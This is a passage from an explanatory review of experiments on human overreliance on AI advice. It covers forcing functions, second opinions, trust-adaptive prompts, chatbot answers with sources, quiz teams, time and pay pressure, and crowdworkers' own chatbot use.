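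### Questions about an AI's plan

Forcing functions can prompt a particular kind of thinking instead of just more thinking. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed writing by a language model. For each of five tasks, such as summarizing a news article or analyzing product reviews, the model presented a step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. The drafts based on those three plans repeated the errors.

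One group picked a step and identified an assumption behind it. Another named the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group clicked a button to continue. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers counted a case as overreliance if the person accepted flawed work.

The group that questioned assumptions had the lowest overreliance rate, and the "what if" group had the highest. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Questioning assumptions may therefore help, "what if" questions may do harm, or each may have a small effect. Doing both exercises had no clear benefit over doing neither.

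The assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw figures but the lowest in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks. In the adjusted analysis, its odds of a correct judgment were less than half those of the control group. People also judged flawed plans more accurately than sound ones in this analysis, the reverse of the raw figures. One simple cause, such as counting incorrect judgments as correct, could explain both reversals. In that case the assumptions group would have clearly outperformed the control group, but the published results are not enough to tell.

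Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though people who answered them accepted the most flawed work. Participants in every group reported about the same mental effort. As with trust, people's opinions of a safeguard don't reliably show whether it works.

### Second opinions

Disagreement between advisers might also make people stop and think. Lu and colleagues tested this in three experiments in which people judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative. The model was right about 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some people saw only the model's verdict, and others also saw another Mechanical Turk worker's.

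The researchers had collected these second opinions from 34 workers who judged the reviews without AI. From this pool, the researchers chose three workers who often agreed with the model (77% of the time on average), three who agreed about half the time and three who seldom agreed (30%). Each participant who was shown second opinions saw them from one of these groups of three.

Second opinions reduced overreliance in every group, most of all when they came from workers who seldom agreed with the model. But they also made people reject more correct advice. When the opinions came from workers who often agreed with it, acceptance of wrong advice fell by 12 percentage points and rejection of correct advice rose by 6. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group.

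A second opinion that disagreed with the model reduced people's acceptance of correct verdicts almost as much as their acceptance of wrong ones. According to the researchers' statistical estimates, a typical participant without a second opinion would accept a typical correct verdict 87% of the time and a wrong one 79% of the time. If a worker who usually agreed with the model disagreed with it, these figures would fall to 67% and 55%.

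The workers' disagreements with the model were weak evidence that it was wrong. Even when a worker who usually agreed with the model disagreed with it, the model was right 57% of the time. The workers who seldom agreed with it were right about only 42% of the reviews, which is worse than guessing. When these workers disagreed with the model, it was right 74% of the time, almost exactly its usual accuracy. Their opinions had the largest effect on participants, who would have done best to ignore them.

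Lu and colleagues think participants may have used the rate of agreement as a quick estimate of the model's accuracy, without trying to work out who was right about each review. The completion times support this. Each review was nearly 300 words long, but the median participant finished all 20, plus the instructions and a survey, in 176 seconds. Reading every review in that time would mean reading about 1,900 words a minute, so most people must have skimmed or skipped the reviews. Anyone who accepted all the model's verdicts would have been right 75% of the time and earned most of the available bonus.

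In the second experiment, 516 people saw second opinions that the researchers attributed to either another worker or another AI. The stated source made no significant difference. Second opinions again made people reject correct advice more often, and in two of the four versions they made people significantly less accurate than having no second opinion.

### The cost in rejected correct advice

Forcing gains right answers when the AI is wrong and loses them when it is right. As with explanations, each effect counts in proportion to how often it occurs, so the net result depends on the AI's accuracy. In the meal experiment, the gain was 19 points and the loss about 5. With second opinions from the workers who usually agreed with the model, they were about 12 and 6. The table applies these figures to AIs of different accuracy, on the assumption that the gain and loss would stay the same:

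| Accuracy of the AI | Change with forcing (meals) | Change with second opinions (reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +4.6 points | +1.1 points |
| 75% | +1.0 points | −1.6 points |
| 90% | −2.6 points | −4.3 points |
| 95% | −3.8 points | −5.2 points |

Forcing people to think before they accept advice stops improving accuracy once the AI is right about 79% of the time in the meal example and about 66% in the example with reviews. These thresholds are rough, because a small change in the estimated loss would shift them considerably. The AI's frequent errors may also have made people in these experiments suspicious, and they might reject correct advice less often if it came from a better system. Whatever the exact thresholds, a more accurate AI means that forcing more often interrupts someone who was about to accept good advice.

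Forcing people to think first may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a correct one. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the meal figures imply that forcing would lose about five right answers for each one it gained. It would then be justified only if an error from following the AI was at least five times as harmful as an error from ignoring it.

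Another drawback is lost time. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to the workday of someone who checks 100 recommendations, and most of that time goes to cases the AI got right.

### Forcing only when people need it

These drawbacks would be smaller if a system interrupted people only when they were likely to accept a mistake. Buçinca and colleagues propose predicting when an intervention would improve the decision and intervening only then. To do this, the system would need some sign that a person is about to make a mistake before anyone knows the right answer.

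One option is to let people choose whether to see a second opinion. In the third experiment by Lu and colleagues, 336 people judged the same movie reviews, and some could request a second opinion by clicking a button, though most of them never did. As a group, the people who had the button still rejected correct advice more often, and they did not accept wrong advice significantly less often.

The results looked better for the 31 people who requested at least one opinion from the workers who usually agreed with the model. The researchers matched them with similar people who had no button. Those who made requests accepted 47% of wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject significantly more correct ones. But people who ask for a second opinion are probably more careful than those who don't, and matching on age, education and similar traits cannot fully remove that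 difference. They were also barely more likely to ask when the model was wrong (51% of the time) than when it was right (47%).

A system could instead respond to how much the person trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

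Answering first was evidently not enough to protect doctors who trusted the AI. The following figures cover only cases where the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's. When doctors had high trust in the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

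The researchers then had the AI give one or two reasons why its own answer might be wrong whenever a person's trust was above 8. This reduced overreliance in those moments by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and the AI, and improved final accuracy. Giving such reasons every time worked less well. When the AI overstated its confidence, giving them every time made highly trusting people do worse than with no intervention.

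Making people pause also reduced overreliance among members of the public answering science questions. When their trust was above 8, the system showed its answer and then made them wait 10 seconds before they could give their own. When trust was below 5, the system instead delayed its answer, showing a message for 10 seconds that the AI was thinking, but people made no better use of the advice.

Srinivasan and Thomason reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31% by giving people arguments for the AI's answer when their trust was low. In a test with a real language model, 30 people received arguments for its answer when their trust was low and against it when their trust was high. When trust was high, they accepted 42% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for a group without the arguments. When trust was low, they rejected 44% of correct answers, compared with 65% for the other group.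 This is the most promising result on forcing because overreliance fell without the usual increase in rejected correct advice.

The experiments were small, however, with 30 members of the public or 20 doctors in each group. The comparisons at high trust may also be biased, because seeing reasons to doubt the AI can change how much people trust it later. People who still reported high trust after seeing those reasons may have differed from the high-trust people in the group that saw none.

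In practice, a system would also have to estimate how much its user trusts it. Few people would rate their trust after every decision, and they rarely learn right away whether a decision was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of each person's answers and the AI's accuracy. None of their five methods scored above 0.5 at detecting high or low trust, on a scale where 1 means finding every such moment with no false alarms.

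It is also unclear how long the benefits last. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested forcing within a single session. Participants in the meal experiment, for example, used each design for only one block of meals. Someone who sees the same pause hundreds of times at work might learn to wait it out without thinking about the case.

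## When the advice comes from a chatbot

In most of the experiments so far, the AI gave a label or a short recommendation for every case, and participants could not question it. A chatbot built on a large language model also gives fluent reasons with nearly every answer, right or wrong. These reasons are arguments for the answer and may not reflect how the model reached it, whereas highlights from a classifier show which words influenced its prediction. People also choose whether to ask a chatbot at all, and after reading an answer they can ask again or open the sources it cites.

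*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), separates reliance from skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it). A person can doubt an answer and not check it, or check it and still miss the error. Nearly all the studies reviewed measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly. A designer who knows only the overreliance rate can't tell whether people never suspected the error or suspected it and failed to find it.

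### Measuring overreliance when asking is optional

The raw acceptance rate assumes that everyone sees the wrong advice. If people can choose whether to ask, some never see it, and the rate has two parts:

Share of AI errors accepted = share of them people ask about × share accepted after asking

Shaw and Nave (2026) measured both parts in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They recruited 359 people through a university laboratory to solve seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to work out the price of the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

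Of the 359 participants, 121 solved the puzzles alone and 238 could open a ChatGPT window next to each one. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. Those with access opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, and when they did, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time.

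The figure of about 80% therefore covers only cases where people asked the chatbot. Across all the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, people asked for that answer and followed it about 42% of the time (52.8% × 79.8%).

Even 42% overstates the harm, because people tend to think of the chatbot's wrong answer themselves. Participants without AI got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. Those with access to a chatbot got 68.5% wrong when its answer was wrong, so its errors added about 14 wrong answers per 100 puzzles. If people who asked the chatbot were as good at the puzzles as people without AI, about two-thirds of the wrong answers they accepted were on puzzles they would have got wrong anyway.

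Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their results are consistent with this, but the data show only participants' answers, not how they reached them. Someone who thinks of 10 cents and then gets "10 cents" from the chatbot may feel that two independent judgments agree. Participants also followed 92.7% of the correct answers they asked for, significantly more than the 79.8% of wrong answers they followed, so at least some of them were evaluating what they read.

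The acceptance rate after asking can also mislead when comparing two designs. Suppose an AI would be wrong on 100 questions. With one design, people ask about 90 of them and accept 60 wrong answers, or 67%. With another, they ask about only the 50 they find hardest and accept 42, or 84%. The second design has the higher rate, even though people accept fewer wrong answers with it. Researchers should therefore report how often people asked as well as how often they accepted the answer.

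The mistakes people have seen an AI make affect whether they use it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 people and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched the tool make one, three or five errors across ten diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

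The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the same error rate to continue, a chance to use the tool would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. They seem to have undervalued the more accurate tool and reacted only weakly to the differences in accuracy. However, they had to write their own instructions and may have doubted that they could write them well.

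Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complicated ones, since a tool that fails at easy tasks is harder to predict. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, not a statistically significant difference. The bids measure willingness to use a tool, so they are relevant to the first part of the formula but not to whether people accept a wrong result.

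### Saying "I don't know"

Most experiments on AI advice require an answer to every question. Outside the laboratory, people can often say they don't know, which may be the safest response to a question they can't answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this response in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

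Every participant saw the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants typed their answers and could decline any question. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

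In the first experiment, people could send each question to the model. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used three recorded model answers for each question and showed participants one of them. In the last experiment, the answer appeared automatically. In the second, third and fourth experiments, some participants could earn 10 cents for each right answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one, with no change for "I don't know".

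| Experiment | People | Advice | Money at stake | Declined to answer: no AI | Declined: with AI | Right: no AI | Right: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | On request, recorded | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | On request, recorded | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | On request, recorded | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
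| 3 | | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | Automatic | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every experiment, people with AI advice almost never answered "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for the advice. The advice also led to wrong answers in place of right ones. In Experiment 4, with no money at stake, people gave about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions without AI and 92 with it. Of the roughly 53 extra wrong answers, about 33 correspond to the drop in "I don't know" answers and 20 to the drop in right answers.

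Marcoccia and colleagues did not report how often people's answers matched the AI's advice, but the accuracy figures suggest that overreliance was very high. By the researchers' answer key, two of the AI's 18 recorded answers were acceptable, so someone who copied every answer would have been right about 11% of the time. With no money at stake, people who had the AI's advice were right 7% to 11% of the time.

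People with AI were also much more confident, even though most of their answers were wrong. In Experiment 2, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. With no money at stake, people without AI gave an average rating of 30 and were right 28% of the time, so their average confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with AI gave an average rating of 76 and were right 10% of the time.

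### What money changed

Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. The researchers expected money to make people decline more questions, but with a smaller increase among people with AI. They did not find that difference in any of the three experiments. Money made people decline slightly more often, most clearly in Experiment 3, where participants saw a reminder of the rule with every question. In that experiment, the rate of declining rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it.

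Money made people use the AI more cautiously. In Experiment 2, they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in Experiment 3, on 4.5 instead of 5.3. Their accuracy rose by five to seven percentage points. Asking less often can't explain the whole improvement, because accuracy also rose in Experiment 4, where people always saw the advice. Some must have rejected answers they would otherwise have accepted.

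Under the payment rule, the average participant with AI in Experiment 4 would still have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for a participant without AI and nothing for someone who typed "I don't know" every time.

Shaw and Nave found a larger improvement when they combined money with feedback. In their third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed 58% of its wrong answers, compared with 80% for people who received neither money nor feedback, and they followed slightly more of its correct ones. The experiment can't separate the effects of money and feedback, but unlike money, feedback on each answer lets people discover that a chatbot makes mistakes.

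### How the choice of questions sets the size of the harm

If people copy nearly every answer, their accuracy will be close to the model's. People without AI answered about 27% of these film questions correctly, so copying the model would have helped if it had been right more often than that. Copying a model that got five of the six right would have raised their accuracy to 83%. The fall to about 9% therefore came from choosing questions that the model could not answer.

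Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge this and say they were not trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. In July 2026 they put the same questions to three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on Monica's vehicle but were often right on the others. People who consulted one of these models would probably have done better than people who worked alone.

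The fall in "I don't know" is harder to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that. Someone who has found that chatbots usually get simple factual questions right could reasonably expect the same here, and so say "I don't know" less often. Guo and colleagues make the same objection to judging reliance by outcomes. The experiments show that people will give up "I don't know" for an answer they cannot verify. As the researchers note, they did not test whether people do so as readily when the AI is usually right, though in that case it would often be the better choice.

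### Reasons, sources and contradictions

People in the film experiments had no sources to open. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sources help. Its 308 online participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A chatbot called Theta answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

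| Theta's response | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

These rates should be compared with how often people choose the wrong answer unaided. The researchers deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Each question had two options, so more than half of people would have given Theta's wrong answer without its advice. This also explains why people accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare correct ones.

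Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong, as they often do with classifiers. Sources made people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. But adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers back up to 77%, almost the rate for an answer alone. Most chatbots explain their answers by default, so 77% is probably more realistic than the lower rate with sources alone.

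Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When they opened a source for a wrong answer, they still accepted the answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% when they did not, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The test was favorable because every link led to a real and relevant page, whereas chatbots sometimes cite irrelevant or invented sources.

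Contradictions also helped people spot errors. Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the answer or looking it up, but a more consistent model would give them fewer such warnings when it was wrong.

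Asking a chatbot follow-up questions seems to be a weak safeguard against its wrong answers. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. The participants then repeated the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, they gave the same final answer as before. In the larger experiment, explanations made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. After a wrong answer without sources, 65% wrote a follow-up question when the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% when it had one.

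General warnings do little to reduce overreliance either. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students followed ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses about as often with a notice that it can make mistakes as without one. Blanchard and colleagues found more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail, although few studies have tested this.

A system could also show more than one possible answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where lay participants saw a model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but produced no significant gain on questions it had got wrong. Evidently, seeing two answers did not give people a reliable way to choose between them.

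### Videos people could have watched

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 participants questions about news events and the history of the Olympics. The answers were in short videos that participants could play at any time, which gave them a reliable way to check every answer. Some also had a chatbot with access to the videos. For one group, the chatbot was helpful in the first two rounds and then, without notice, gave plausible but wrong answers in the third.

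People who had not watched the relevant part of the video were right only about 20% of the time in that round. Their accuracy was 29 percentage points lower than that of similar people without AI for short videos (under a minute) and 32 points lower for long ones (one to five minutes). Among people who had watched the relevant part, the gap was only 9 points for short videos and 5 for long ones. Seeing the answer for themselves protected most people from the chatbot's errors, although those who watched may also have been more attentive in general.

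Across all rounds, participants with a chatbot answered 42% of questions by asking it without playing the relevant part of the video, and this became more common from one round to the next. They checked the chatbot's answer against the video afterward on fewer questions. When the chatbot's answers became wrong, that share rose from 8% to 16% for short videos and from 10% to 14% for long ones, so a few people seem to have become suspicious. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

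Møller and colleagues say their results apply to a chatbot that earns people's trust before it changes, as this one did over two rounds. Until then, relying on it had worked well. People who skipped the video were 27 to 35 points more accurate with the helpful chatbot than without it. Checking every answer in the first two rounds would have taken extra time and turned up few mistakes.

### Quiz teams that answered first

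The lowest overreliance rate was among people who knew a lot about the subject. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. On one type of question, each team agreed on its own answer before seeing answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team then gave a final answer. Question writers had made the questions hard for both people and AI.

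Teams that were right at first switched to an AI's wrong answer only 1.7% of the time. This rate seems to count every question the team first got right, including those the AIs also got right, so the switch rate for wrong advice alone would be higher. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams that were right at first switched to it more than 10% of the time.

Agreement between AIs is useful evidence if they make different mistakes. It was usually useful in this tournament, and teams that cited agreement as their reason for changing an answer were always right to change it. But systems built on the same or similar models may share errors, and correct teams were most often misled when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. An AI that agreed with a team could also stop the team from correcting itself. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed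 to take the right answer 64.5% of the time.

The same players relied heavily on AI when they were uncertain. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or was not confident in the one it had, and it then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. So on about 13 of every 100 questions, an uncertain team adopted a wrong AI answer. Teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong one on fewer than one in 100 questions.

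Adopting the AIs' answers was still a good strategy, since the teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing them and 81.7% afterward. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%, but no team could have done that reliably. The teams also got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time in early rounds and 75% later. Confidence scores helped little, as teams that followed them were right only 52% of the time. Teams were more likely to abandon a wrong answer when explanations cited specific clues in the question.

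### Prior knowledge and the means to check

People can reject a wrong answer if they already know the right one or can find it. Prior knowledge made a large difference for the quiz teams, who almost never gave up a right answer but adopted nearly every AI answer when they were unsure. Being able to check helped in the video experiment and in the earlier experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, in which employees who had the relevant company document seldom used a model's made-up text. Participants in the film experiments usually had neither the knowledge nor a source to consult, and their accuracy fell almost to the accuracy of the recorded answers.

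Being able to check a chatbot's answer doesn't help people who don't check. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can add that to $1.10 for the bat and get $1.20, which is more than the puzzle's total. When Shaw and Nave's participants asked the chatbot about puzzles like this, they followed about four out of five of its wrong answers. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source.

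The contrast between these studies has other possible causes. The quiz teams had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, could discuss it and were competing to win. Shaw and Nave's participants worked alone and could ask the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle. People also chose whether to watch a video or open a link, so those who checked may have differed from those who did not. Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on checking, since they randomly varied whether answers came with sources. When answers had no explanation, sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, even though people seldom opened them.

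Two groups that treat advice the same way can have different overreliance rates because one knows more of the right answers. Suppose people accept 2% of wrong answers when they know the right one and 96% when they don't, roughly as the quiz teams did. A group that knows the right answer in half of the cases will accept 49% of the wrong advice, and a group that knows it in 90% will accept about 11%. These shares refer only to cases the AI gets wrong, which people may know less about than the rest of their work.

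## Pay, time pressure and differences between people

How often people accept wrong advice also depends on how long they have for each decision, what they lose by making a mistake, and whether they learn the right answer afterward. Even under the same conditions, some people accept far more wrong advice than others.

### Treating aliens against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had participants play doctors to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules for choosing a medicine. One rule might prescribe tranquilizers for an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure, and participants might have to infer the low blood pressure from another rule. Everything they needed was on the screen. One medicine was best, and another was acceptable but covered fewer symptoms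 and earned half marks.

In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, a simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. They counted following a second-best or wrong recommendation as overreliance. This is broader than the usual definition, and people may accept second-best advice more readily because it passes a quick check.

Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle, and others saw it only after answering. A third group got a random mix of both formats and no advice. Participants under time pressure saw one clock with the time left in the session and another that counted down from a recommended 60 seconds per alien. When the second clock reached zero, it turned red and kept counting, but nothing else happened.

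In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without clocks. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with clocks throughout or without them. (Both totals include a smaller group that never had AI advice.)

| Experiment | Advice | Bad advice accepted, no clocks | Bad advice accepted, clocks | Seconds per alien, no clocks | Seconds per alien, clocks |
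|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shown first | 51% | 56% | 48 | 39 |
| 1 | After an answer | 37% | 42% | 65 | 56 |
| 1 | Mixed | 59% | 65% | 61 | 44 |
| 2 | Shown first | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| 2 | After an answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |
| 2 | Mixed | 50% | 44% | 76 | 54 |

In the second experiment, time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59% among people who saw the advice immediately. Swaroop and colleagues had expected this because people tend to start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it, and they stop adjusting sooner when they are in a hurry. Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice accepted significantly less bad advice than those who saw it immediately, though the three groups' rates did not differ significantly without time pressure.

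The first experiment did not show a significant effect of time pressure on people who saw the advice first, probably because the pressure carried over. After working under a time limit, people kept much the same pace and habits in later blocks without one. An experiment that tests the same people with and without time pressure may therefore underestimate its effect.

Under time pressure, accuracy fell from 77% to 74% among people who saw the advice first, and from 66% to 51% among people without AI. The AI was therefore most useful under time pressure, even though people accepted more of its bad advice. At the average speeds in the second experiment, a person who saw the advice first would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without time pressure and 29 with it. They would accept about seven bad recommendations per session instead of about three, and earn about 22 marks instead of 12.

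How often people see advice can also affect how much bad advice they accept. Without time pressure, people in the mixed group, who saw advice first only some of the time, accepted more bad advice when it came first than people who always saw it first. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, and they did not find it under time pressure.

### When a mistake costs money

Haduong and Smith added stakes to a task that means little to most people, judging whether hotel reviews are genuine. Participants normally earned 50 cents for each right answer. Under payment pressure, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. Under time pressure, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another also saw highlighted words, and a third saw a short reason ChatGPT had written to support the verdict.

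Payment pressure made people slower but did not clearly improve their decisions. They took 40% longer over their first answers and 10% longer to consider the advice. But the share of right answers they kept when the advice was wrong (RSR) fell by 6% in the group with no explanations and by 8% in the group with written reasons. Only the 8% fall was statistically significant. The group with written reasons also switched to correct advice 5% less often. People who saw highlighted words took more correct advice under payment pressure without giving up more right answers.

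Time pressure had a larger effect. Among people shown written reasons, those under time pressure abandoned significantly more right answers for wrong advice and took significantly less correct advice. Haduong and Smith think anxious participants relied on the AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who followed the AI more would have taken more correct advice as well. The written reasons had helped people use the advice well when there was no added pressure, so perhaps people in a hurry did not read them properly.

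The experiment made it hard for payment to have an effect, because participants had little to gain from trying harder. The advice was no better than a coin toss, and unaided people are right only about 55% of the time, but participants under payment pressure had to be right 62% of the time to avoid losing money. A guaranteed wage of $20 an hour also limited what anyone could lose. Each participant went through all three conditions, so the effects of one kind of pressure may have carried over into the next.

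Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, where a careful person could see the path cross a wall. Having money at stake also made people somewhat more cautious with a chatbot's answers about films. Pay seems to make people try harder, but that helps them catch an error only if the case contains evidence of it.

### How crowdworkers earn their money

Few researchers vary pay deliberately, and the schemes they use differ widely. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI. Of these, 47 mention both a base payment and a bonus, 36 mention only a base payment, five mention only a bonus, and eight do not mention pay at all. The review gives the number with only a base payment as 41, which seems to include the five with only a bonus.

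Flat pay can reward people for accepting advice without checking it. Suppose a study pays $2.50 for 20 decisions. A worker who accepts every recommendation finishes in 5 minutes and earns the equivalent of $30 an hour. A worker who checks each one takes 15 minutes and earns the equivalent of $10 an hour.

Small bonuses barely change this. If the study adds 5 cents per right answer, and checking raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, the careful worker gets two more answers right and earns an extra 10 cents for 10 more minutes of work. A bonus for passing a threshold can fail too. One study in the review paid $5 to anyone who was right more than 65% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a worker could earn that bonus by accepting all its advice. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by setting the threshold above their model's accuracy.

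Another solution is to fix the length of the session. Swaroop and colleagues paid $7 for a set period of work, so nobody could leave early by agreeing with the AI. They also gave $3 to the best performer in each condition, but with about 46 people in most conditions, an average participant could expect only about 7 cents from it. Many participants still accepted a lot of bad advice, so wanting to finish early can't fully explain overreliance.

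Pay can also encourage people to think before they see advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants answered law-school and estimation questions before and after seeing a language model's advice, and could earn a bonus at both stages. If only the final answer earns money, people have little reason to take the first one seriously. The paper argues that showing advice together with the question gives people less reason to engage and can make overreliance rates artificially high. But the higher rate may be more realistic for workplaces where software shows its advice immediately.

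Researchers usually set pay by rule of thumb, and only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how it might have affected the results. Five discuss how the researchers explained the payment scheme to participants, which matters because a bonus can only motivate people who know about it. In one study, participants heard that at least the top half would get a $2 bonus, but everyone received it. Readers will often be unable to tell whether two overreliance rates differ because of the interface or the pay.

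### Chatbots and false credentials

Pay also gives participants a reason to let a chatbot do the task, which adds a second source of advice that the researchers don't know about. The chatbot may correct the study's wrong advice on a logic question, making the measured overreliance rate too low, or repeat the error on a question that most models get wrong. Chatbot use can also spoil the comparison with people who are supposed to be working without AI.

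The most direct evidence suggests that participants rarely use AI to complete studies on Prolific. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their Prolific records. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT in a study, but only 1% of their 712,930 submissions involved it. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, so the 1% figure may be too high for Prolific as a whole. It may also be too low, because most of them used other AI services that the researchers could not observe.

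At that level, the effect on an overreliance rate is negligible. If a chatbot answers for 1% of participants, the rate can change by at most one percentage point. But the problem could be much worse in a particular study, since 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT. Multiple-choice questions don't prevent this, because about half of these submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Workers also ran little risk, since researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions for payment, including all 60 for tasks whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

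Chatbot use appears to be far more common among participants on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a privacy survey with 250 people in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted text. They suspected it in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm this, and written answers are especially tempting to hand to a chatbot. Most of the early overreliance experiments used Mechanical Turk, but they ran before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so this problem does not affect their results. Repeating one of those experiments there today might largely measure how chatbots respond to advice.

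Participants can also lie about their qualifications, so Srinivasan and Thomason, who recruited doctors through Prolific, discarded anyone whose unaided diagnoses were close to random guessing. Swaroop and colleagues excluded about a fifth of their recruits for failing practice puzzles, so their rates cover only people who had shown they could do the task.

### Feedback after each decision

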